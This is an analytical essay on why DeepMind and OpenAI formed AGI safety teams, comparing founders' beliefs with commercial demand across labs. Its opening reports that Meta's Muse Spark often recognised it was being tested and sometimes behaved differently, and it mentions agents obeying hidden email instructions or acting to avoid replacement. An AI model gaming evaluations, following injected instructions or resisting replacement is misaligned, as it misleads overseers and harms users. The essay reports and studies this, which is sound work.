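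Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own experiments, the model said it suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests, but in only 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that this changed the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests can't rule this out.

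Much of Meta's testing relied on methods developed elsewhere. One of the tests for stealth came from Google DeepMind, and the staged conflicts in the table came from Anthropic. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers at the university had developed with Scale AI. As with RLHF, Meta could adopt research that others had funded.

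Meta has continued this work in two reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons at greater length, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes interviews with the model before its release. Meta's alignment group has named staff, a continuing program and a clear concern with loss of control. It is doubtful whether the group's main job is research on future AI, since most of its publications report tests of models that Meta is about to release. The group is a borderline case, but it is closer to an AGI safety team than anything FAIR had in the 2010s.

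### Zuckerberg's argument from demand

In September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Zuckerberg made the commercial case for alignment himself. He replied on X that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security, without first asking everyone else to delay. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies Muse as Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user.

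ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that people will reject AI that doesn't act as they intend, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind its competitors. In his view, companies also face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. His position is far from that of 2017, when he called warnings about AI irresponsible, but he could make this argument without coming to fear AGI. He was also arguing that each lab could be trusted to set its own pace, and Meta's voluntary delay was a convenient example.

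His argument works for failures that users notice and dislike. It is weaker when a model pleases its user but harms bystanders, a problem that Askell and her co-authors described in 2019. Legal liability helps with that, but only up to what a company can pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Legg feared. Customers are also unlikely to know whether a model would behave differently outside a test.

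Commercial demand may be a stronger reason for safety research on agents than it was for chatbots. In its April report, Meta treated many of its agent tests as a baseline for the future, because Meta AI could not yet use people's connected accounts to carry out long plans. Once a company sells a program that can, a model that obeys hidden instructions in an email or takes harmful actions to avoid being replaced becomes an expensive product defect. Zuckerberg did not say which problems caused the delay, so the delay is not evidence that demand led Meta to do this research. But demand could plausibly support research on controlling agents even where it had not supported research on controlling AGI.

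### Suleyman's superintelligence team at Microsoft

In May 2023, soon after Bing Chat came out, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Microsoft did not announce an AGI safety team afterward.

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pressed Google for an ethics board, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI. He had argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that societies urgently needed ways to contain powerful technologies such as AI. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people, stay under human control and have limited autonomy. Medical diagnosis was one of the first planned uses.

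Suleyman fairly clearly brought his concern about containment with him to Microsoft. He had been writing about it before Microsoft hired him, and the company had sold AI based on OpenAI's models for years without giving containment such a prominent place in its plans. But his team's main job is to build superintelligence, so it is not an AGI safety team as defined here, even if Microsoft takes his fears seriously.

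Suleyman announced the team about a week after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025. The contract had previously restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, so its revision explains the timing in a way his beliefs don't. Microsoft also wanted to depend less on OpenAI. These two reasons explain why Microsoft set up a team to build advanced AI, while Suleyman's beliefs better explain why he said so much about limits when he announced it.

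### The Google merger

Google worked on chatbot safety before it had a chatbot product. In 2022 its researchers, many of them at Brain, described how they had trained LaMDA, the model that later powered the first version of Bard. Crowdworkers labeled answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained the model to predict those labels. The system then discarded answers it predicted were unsafe and chose the best of the rest. Brain's leaders didn't fear AGI, but this was product-safety work that Google could expect to use.

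Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind a month later. Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. Brain had no AGI safety team, so the combined lab kept DeepMind's.

In an August 2024 update, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that that group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which nearly doubled its size. Legg was its executive sponsor. A separate group, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for Google's current models. In April 2024 Google also moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, to put them closer to where it built its models.

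The existence of a separate Gemini group suggests that Google's AGI safety team was not simply doing product work under another name. The safety team's growth fits a modest version of the demand explanation, in which frightened founders start a team and a company with products pays for it to expand. It could equally reflect the growth of the whole lab or new pressure from governments. Google also stopped being a test of skeptical leadership when it put Hassabis in charge, because he and Legg brought a safety team that predated the product by about seven years.

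### Comparing the companies' output

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, picked out likely safety papers by keyword, and used a language model to check their choices and sort the papers into eight categories. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint work twice, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of each paper's authors.

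After this adjustment, 16% of the companies' generative-AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues single out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for having far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. All three had founders who worried about AGI. Microsoft is not in that group, although it published nearly six times as many papers on generative AI as OpenAI did:

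| Company | Citations per paper | Papers on generative AI | Citations (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17.7 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12.6 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 12.0 |

Meta's total is probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's. They also combined Google's papers with DeepMind's, which hides any difference between the former Google Brain and DeepMind. Their figures omit the full InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and is the best-known example of safety research that improved a product.

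The categories also don't show which research was done because of demand. "Alignment" includes making a model helpful to its users as well as studying whether it deceives people or seeks power, so improving a customer-service bot and testing a model for scheming could both count as alignment research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to both commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk. That seems right, but their counts don't show how much each contributed.

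Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or factual errors, even though products were already causing lawsuits. One might expect more if companies did research mainly to fix their products, as a simple version of the demand explanation implies. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have reason not to publish findings that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. They also note that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to keep results from competitors. A count of papers may therefore miss some of the research that demand produces.

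The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on safety. For its winter 2025 index, according to Fortune (2025), a panel of AI academics and governance experts examined public material on eight companies and survey answers from five of them. Microsoft was not among the eight. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first of nine companies in the summer 2026 edition with a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Labs whose founders worried about AGI again ranked highest, but the institute shares that worry and its graders reward companies for planning for AGI.

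Meta's record in the index is more useful for the test because it covers the company before and after its new leadership arrived. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which reposts coverage of the 2024 edition, says Meta received a failing grade more than a year after it put a chatbot into its apps. The Independent reported that Meta got another F, for existential safety, in the winter 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth overall, up from sixth. Meta gained one of those two places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

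The improvement followed the new staff, the framework on loss of control and the Muse Spark report, so having a chatbot to sell doesn't explain its timing well. The index rewards companies for publishing such documents, but a company can publish more of them while weakening its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the same reviewers found Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

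## How much the comparison proves about founders' beliefs

Before 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders feared AGI, had AGI safety teams. Google Brain, FAIR and Microsoft Research, whose leaders were less worried, did not, though the judgment on Google Brain is a close call. This is what we would expect if founders' beliefs explain why labs had these teams, but DeepMind and OpenAI also had other things in common. The table describes all five labs in that period.

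| Lab | Leaders' view of AGI risk | AGI as a goal | Parent company | Research style | Ties to outside safety groups | AGI safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg thought it serious | Yes, for the whole lab | Google, from 2014 | Free research alongside large directed projects | Joint research with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Yes, from 2016 or 2017 |
| OpenAI | Altman and Musk thought it serious | Yes, for the whole lab | None | Small groups at first, then large directed projects | Open Philanthropy grant and board member | Yes, from 2016 |
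| Google Brain | Dean was not worried about catastrophe | No official goal | Google | Staff chose their topics | Through individual researchers | No, but a close call |
| FAIR | LeCun and Zuckerberg dismissed it | Yes, for LeCun and a small group | Facebook | Staff mostly chose their topics | None found | None found |
| Microsoft Research | Horvitz thought it small and distant but worth studying | Only for a group set up in 2017 | Microsoft | Staff mostly chose their topics | Through Horvitz's panels | None found |

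DeepMind and OpenAI, the two labs with safety teams, differed from the other three in more than their founders' beliefs. They were the only ones that began outside a large company and the only ones that made AGI the purpose of the whole organization. They also had closer ties to outside safety groups. Any of these differences could be the reason they had safety teams, or part of it.

### DeepMind and Google Brain

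In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the method of difference, which narrows down such possibilities by comparing a case in which something happened with a case in which it did not. If the two cases are alike in every respect but one, that difference is the cause or an essential part of it. A chemist can come close to this by preparing two identical flasks and adding a drop of acid to one. A researcher who studies companies has to find a suitable pair in the historical record, and there may not be one.

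DeepMind and Google Brain are the closest pair here. From 2014 they had the same parent, which funded both, had one reputation to protect and could profit from either lab's discoveries. Both worked mainly on deep learning and competed for the same small group of researchers. Yet by 2017 DeepMind had a safety team and Brain, on balance, did not. Google's wealth, legal worries and hopes of selling AI therefore can't explain the difference by themselves.

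The two labs differed in more than their leaders' opinions. DeepMind wanted to build AGI, had joined Google on special terms and kept more distance from Google's products. It was also in London, about an hour from Oxford, where one of the two people who wrote its first safety paper worked. Mill's method can't show which of these differences mattered.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson thought that researchers who make such comparisons nearly always conclude more than a few cases can support. In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), he listed four assumptions they must make to use Mill's methods this way: causes always produce their effects, there are no measurement errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not depend on each other. He thought these assumptions were normally inappropriate for social life.

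All four are doubtful for DeepMind and Brain. Legg's fear did not always produce a safety team, since DeepMind went about six years without one. If Brain's interpretability researchers count as a safety team, the difference between the labs disappears. A safety team could easily have several causes. Money and fear might also have a large effect only in combination. Mill's method would rule money out as a cause because both labs had Google's money, but DeepMind could hardly have kept so many safety researchers without it.

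One remedy is to compare conditional probabilities, as Sekhon recommends in *Quality Meets Quantity*, rather than look for causes that work every time. This means comparing how often the outcome occurs with the suspected cause and how often it occurs without it. Both labs with worried founders had safety teams, and none of the other three labs did. If Brain in fact had one, the rate among those three would be one in three. That single exception would prove, on Mill's strict reading, that founders' belief was unnecessary. Teams would still be more common where founders were worried, which is what matters in Sekhon's approach, but percentages based on two and three labs are weak evidence.

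A further difficulty is that the causal question is really about DeepMind alone. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, defines a cause by what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Let $Y$ be 1 if DeepMind has a safety team by 2017 and 0 if it does not. The effect of the founders' fear is then

$$Y_{\text{DeepMind, fear}} - Y_{\text{DeepMind, no fear}}$$

The first term is 1. Nobody can observe the second, which describes a hypothetical DeepMind whose founders shared Legg's ambition but not his worry. Google Brain is a poor substitute for that lab because it lacked both the ambition and the worry.

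### Wanting AGI and fearing it

FAIR is a better comparison in this respect. LeCun wanted machines with human-level intelligence but did not fear them, and his lab seems to have had no AGI safety team.

Only a small part of FAIR worked toward AGI, so a critic could say that its lack of a safety team is consistent with the idea that the ambition to build AGI leads labs to create such teams. The ideal test would be a large lab wholly devoted to AGI and led by a skeptic of AI risk like LeCun, but no such lab existed in the 2010s. Jeffrey Hawkins's brain-inspired project combined that goal with that skepticism, but it was far smaller than DeepMind.

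The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had the opposite combination. It feared AGI but did not try to compete with the big labs in building it, and it spent its money on safety research. This shows that fear of AGI can lead an organization to fund such research without commercial ambition. But MIRI was a nonprofit funded by donations, so its example is weak evidence of what a company would do.

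The two motives are also hard to separate within one person. Someone who expects AGI within twenty years has more reason both to build it and to fear it than someone who expects it in a century. Legg's belief that human-level AI would arrive early might therefore explain his ambition, his worry and some of DeepMind's hiring.

### How likely the match is by chance

Suppose that founders' beliefs have no effect on safety teams, and that exactly two of the five labs have teams. There are

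$$\binom{5}{2} = 10$$

possible pairs of labs, all equally likely to be the two with teams. Only one pair consists of DeepMind and OpenAI, so luck alone would give a perfect match 1 time in 10.

If Google Brain also had a team, three of the ten possible groups of three labs include both DeepMind and OpenAI, so the chance that both labs with worried founders have teams is 3 in 10. Microsoft is uncertain in a different way, because Horvitz thought the risk needed work but did not think it serious. Counting him as a believer also gives 3 in 10.

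| How one counts the labs | Labs with believers | Labs with teams | Chance of a match at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried founders and teams only at DeepMind and OpenAI | 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Google Brain also had a team | 2 of 5 | 3 | 3 in 10 |
| Microsoft also had a believer | 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 in 10 |
| Both changes | 3 of 5 | 3 | 7 in 10 |
| First line, with Anthropic added | 3 of 6 | 3 | 1 in 20 |

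Two debatable decisions are therefore enough to turn a suggestive result into one that luck would usually produce.

Anthropic fits the pattern, because its founders feared AGI and it worked on safety from the start, but it is not an independent case. Its founders came from OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, who had led safety work there, so its team largely continued one already in the count. It also began in 2021, after the period compared here. Including it would make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because only one of the 20 possible groups of three labs out of six would exactly match the three whose founders feared AGI.

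Even the original five weren't fully independent. Musk helped start OpenAI partly to counter DeepMind. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists the exhibits from his lawsuit, his first idea for a name was "Freemind", which he saw as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". A larger sample would have the same problem, since Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of their 72 AGI projects shared staff or parent organizations, or worked together.

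The figure of 1 in 10 is also easy to misread. It is the chance of seeing this match if beliefs don't matter, and someone who wants the chance that beliefs matter has to bring in other assumptions. Take a reader who starts at even odds and thinks that, if founders' beliefs do matter, this exact match would occur half the time. The reader's probability that they matter should rise to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 83\%$$

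This calculation overstates the case for founders' beliefs because it compares that explanation only with luck. It gives equal support to any trait that only DeepMind and OpenAI shared, including fear of AGI, the goal of building it and a start outside a large company. It is weak evidence against coincidence and doesn't show which of these traits mattered.

A worse problem is that people noticed DeepMind and OpenAI because of their safety teams, while the calculation assumes that somebody picked the five labs without knowing which had one. Scott Alexander's essay, as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) presents it, opens with the observation that two of the biggest AI safety teams were at the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable. Choosing cases partly by whether they had a safety team produces some of the match by itself.

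A fairer method would first set a rule for which labs to include, such as every company lab with at least fifty deep learning researchers in 2016, and then investigate each one. If the rule added three labs with neither a worried leader nor a safety team, the chance of a perfect match by luck would fall to 1 in 28. But if one of the three had a team without a worried leader, the chance that both labs with worried leaders had teams by luck would be about 1 in 9, roughly where it started. Baidu and Tencent would be natural candidates, although there is little evidence on either.

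Small comparisons are still useful. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) list several arguments for them, including that a case is not the same as an observation and that close study can reveal how a cause works. OpenAI is only one case, but its founders left many dated emails, which are a better guide to their motives than adding another lab to the comparison would be.

### Recruitment, reputation, revenue and donors

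OpenAI's founders thought about recruitment. In December 2015, while drafting the lab's announcement with Altman, Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", The Verge reports. Ilya Sutskever later told Musk that sharing research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* has the full passage. The announcement's warning about the damage AI could do may therefore have been both sincere and a way to appeal to idealistic applicants.

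The private plans are harder to explain as publicity. In October 2015 Altman suggested a "Safety Board", with himself and Musk as its first members, which would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. The next month he proposed putting a similar rule in the bylaws and mentioning it in researchers' employment contracts. But he had a reason to please Musk, whom he was asking for a very large donation. The plans also concerned who could approve a release, and none of them called for hiring people to do safety research.

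Musk came closest to stating the belief explanation. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". But the action he meant was giving the new lab his time and openly admitting his involvement.

The founders had given some thought to income before Amodei arrived and before the 2017 quarrel over a for-profit company. In the same November exchange, Musk proposed a nonprofit that would still aim to bring in more than it spent at some point. Greg Brockman was much blunter in his private notes, asking himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as Fortune (2026) reported from the judge's order. By then the safety program was more than a year old, and nothing in the released emails or notes connects it to money.

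Donors who cared about safety had some influence too. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, of which Open Philanthropy's $30 million would be at most a third. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, disliked the plan for a for-profit company and may have offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, according to what Altman told Musk's chief of staff, Shivon Zilis, who recorded it in her notes. A donor who could bargain over the lab's legal form could presumably also encourage its safety research. But that research started before the grant, and funders' influence doesn't explain the safety research at DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AGI, was an early investor there, but Google bought out the investors in 2014, about two years before the first dedicated safety researchers arrived.

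Google, Facebook and Microsoft wanted the same staff, had far bigger reputations to protect and expected to earn much more from AI. If recruitment, reputation or expected revenue alone could produce an AGI safety team, at least one of their labs should have had a clear example of one. This is the best argument against explaining the safety teams by commercial motives rather than founders' beliefs.

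The best reply is that these pressures did not affect all the labs equally. A young scientist worried about AGI in 2016 had little reason to join a lab that worked mostly on image recognition, and a worried foundation had no sensible way to give $30 million to Google. Both looked for organizations trying to build AGI. A safety team would therefore have helped OpenAI's recruiting more than FAIR's.

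Expected revenue may also have differed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that before ChatGPT most people at his company were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims. The Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* quotes him explaining why Microsoft invested anyway. A company whose staff doubt that general-purpose AI will work soon has little reason to prepare to sell it safely, whatever its leaders think about catastrophe.

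The reply is convincing about researchers and donors, but it only partly defends the demand explanation. The worried scientist and foundation are acting on fear of AGI, so the explanation still depends on belief, though now on the beliefs of the people who came to the founders rather than those of the founders themselves.

### Worried staff and worried founders

If frightened researchers choose labs with frightened founders, comparing labs will make it look as though the founders' fear alone explains the labs' safety work. Several *Concrete Problems* authors ended up at OpenAI in this way. This makes the founders' beliefs hard to separate from the researchers', but there are two periods when a lab seems to have had one without the other.

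| | Researchers who wanted to work on AGI safety | Few or no such researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Founder feared AGI** | DeepMind from 2016, OpenAI from 2016: a team | DeepMind, 2010 to 2015: no team |
| **Leaders did not fear AGI** | Google Brain, 2016 to 2018: research but probably no team | FAIR: no team found |

On this reading, a lab needed both a worried founder and interested researchers to form a lasting safety team. Legg's worry was not enough while there was hardly anyone to hire, and Amodei and Olah's interest produced a paper at Brain but no lasting group. Lieberson said Mill's methods can't handle causes that depend on each other in this way. The argument is also slightly circular, because the main evidence that DeepMind lacked such researchers before 2016 is that it didn't have a team of them.

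Staff could disagree with a founder about safety even at a lab where both were worried about it. Musk once called an OpenAI intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him about safety at a company meeting. Amodei, then a team lead for AI safety, helped present Achiam with a trophy of a golden donkey's backside. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* describes the judge holding the trophy in court while she decided whether to admit it as evidence. OpenAI's safety researchers evidently had their own ideas and did not take instruction from the founder who had warned the public most loudly about AI.

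OpenAI's safety program continued after Musk stopped his usual $5 million quarterly donation in August 2017 and left the board early the next year. This suggests that his fear mattered more to starting OpenAI than to keeping its safety research going. It doesn't show what would have happened without any worried founder, because Altman remained.

Economists have also found reasons not to give founders all the credit. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) examined US startups where someone died early, because such deaths usually have nothing to do with how the business is doing. Losing an employee who had joined in the first year reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing a later joiner did only slight, temporary damage. Amodei joined OpenAI within its first year, so he belongs to the group whose loss would be expected to matter.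 Revenue is very different from safety research, but the study makes it plausible that one early researcher could shape a lab for years.

Founders also affect whether employees stay. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) also used early deaths and US census records, and found that more employees left after a founder's departure. The effect was greater in older and larger startups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. Legg may therefore have helped keep DeepMind's safety researchers there by staying himself, although the study did not look at why particular people stayed.

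### Research on how founders shape organizations

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the best-known account of why an organization's beginnings matter. He argued in 1965 that organizations take on traits typical of their surroundings at the time of founding, according to the entry *Imprinting* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management. His claim, now called imprinting, was about the period and the resources available in it, though people often cite it as if it were about founders' personalities.

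Stinchcombe's idea doesn't explain these labs very well if "surroundings" means the period in which they were founded. DeepMind, Google Brain, FAIR and OpenAI all began between 2010 and 2015, but only DeepMind and OpenAI had clear safety teams. The idea works better if "surroundings" means the people and books around the founders. DeepMind's Legg had taken a prize from an organization that feared superhuman AI, and OpenAI's Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so in this sense their labs began in different surroundings from FAIR. But this version of the idea is hard to distinguish from the explanation based on founders' beliefs.

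A later study, *Set in Stone* by Li, Liu and colleagues, tested the lasting influence of founding on a larger scale, using 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021. It scored each company's culture by how often its executives used words connected with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in calls with investors. Lasting differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in these scores, and differences between chief executives for 13%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher when they went public scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years. This influence persisted after the founders were gone but then faded somewhat.

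These results suggest why Bill Gates's concern in 2015 had so little effect at Microsoft, which was then forty years old. They also suggest that a new lab inside Google or Facebook would start with much of its parent's culture. Li and colleagues also found signs of sorting, since employees whose values seemed to fit the company badly were more likely to leave. But safety wasn't among the five values they studied, and how much a company talks about integrity to investors is a doubtful measure of its integrity. They also estimated founders' and chief executives' values partly from family origins, which is much less direct than reading a founder's essay about extinction.

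Founders may also make it easier for a young company to change direction. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* examined startups that had lost a founder to an early death. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports that these startups became about 50% less likely to change. This fits the idea that a founder can get a company to try something unusual, and DeepMind hired its first dedicated safety researchers while all three founders were still there. But most changes a startup makes have little in common with setting up a research team.

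This literature gives reason to expect that founders' beliefs could influence hiring for years, but it is weaker on how that happens. In *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, Becker (2025) writes that knowledge of the process is still limited, sixty years after Stinchcombe. For DeepMind and OpenAI, we lack an account of how founders' beliefs may have affected the decision to hire.

### What the founders said later

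Founders' later explanations are poor evidence for that step. In April 2026 Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him "specieist", according to Fortune (2026). The date of that argument is in doubt. A reader of *OpenAI Email Archives*, an online compilation of the founders' messages, pointed out that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. The New York Times placed it in July 2015. If the later date is right, the insult cannot have prompted Altman's plan for a lab, because Musk had already replied "Agree on all" to that plan the month before.

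Readers of the archive disagreed about what the emails show. One saw no sign that the founders had ever rationally discussed how their lab would do good. Another replied that this was overstated, because Musk and Altman had both met Bostrom in 2015 and Altman had published careful essays on the subject. A third suspected that without Page's remark, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, since people like him want to do the most important thing themselves and think they can do it best. That is a plausible explanation for the decision to start a lab, and it would explain why Musk worried about Hassabis as well as Page, but it explains much less about why the lab studied safety.

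The lawsuit gave both Musk and OpenAI a reason to simplify the history. Musk needed to show that he had funded a charity with a noble purpose, and OpenAI wrote in its own defense that it had always been a "mission-driven organization". Neither would have gained by saying that the safety research began because one good researcher happened to be available.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. So the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The judge had also said early on that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI. The lawyers therefore had little reason to look for documents about safety hiring, and the absence of such documents from the published exhibits doesn't show that none exist.

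Several witnesses, including two former board members, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Much earlier, in September 2017, his colleagues Brockman and Sutskever had asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If Altman exaggerated his fear in 2015, the belief explanation loses some of its evidence at OpenAI, but not all of it. Scientists who read his essay when deciding where to work couldn't know his motives, so the fear it expressed might have attracted safety researchers even if he was mostly ambitious.

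### Whether belief was necessary, sufficient or only helpful

Founders' beliefs were clearly not enough to produce a safety team. For about six years, DeepMind had a founder who feared AGI but no safety team, and Gates's concern did not lead Microsoft to create one.

The belief also wasn't necessary for safety research, since Google Brain produced an influential agenda without it. It is harder to say whether a lab needed the belief to form a safety team. None of the three skeptical labs clearly had such a team, but Brain came close, and three labs are too few to show that skeptical labs never form one. The Czech company GoodAI remains a possible counterexample.

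"Helpful" is the safest description of the founders' beliefs, but it probably understates their effect. Legg wrote safety papers, Altman included safety in the plan for OpenAI before it had staff, and the researchers who cared most about safety tended to join DeepMind or OpenAI. It seems about 75% likely that at least one of these labs would have started its safety team years later, or not before its first product, if its founders had shared LeCun's opinion. That estimate is a judgment based on the whole record, not a result of the arithmetic above.

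A few documents could substantially change how much the comparison proves. DeepMind's hiring requests from 2015 and 2016 would show whether Legg asked for safety researchers and what reasons he gave. A rejected proposal for a safety group at Google Brain or FAIR would be strong evidence that skeptical leaders kept such groups out, while an approved budget for one would seriously weaken the explanation based on founders' beliefs. Letters from candidates who turned down FAIR could show whether LeCun's opinion put them off. For OpenAI, the most useful documents would be messages between the founders and Amodei before he joined in 2016. If Altman or Brockman approached him because they wanted a safety group, the founders deserve much of the credit. If he asked for one as a condition of coming, he deserves most of it.
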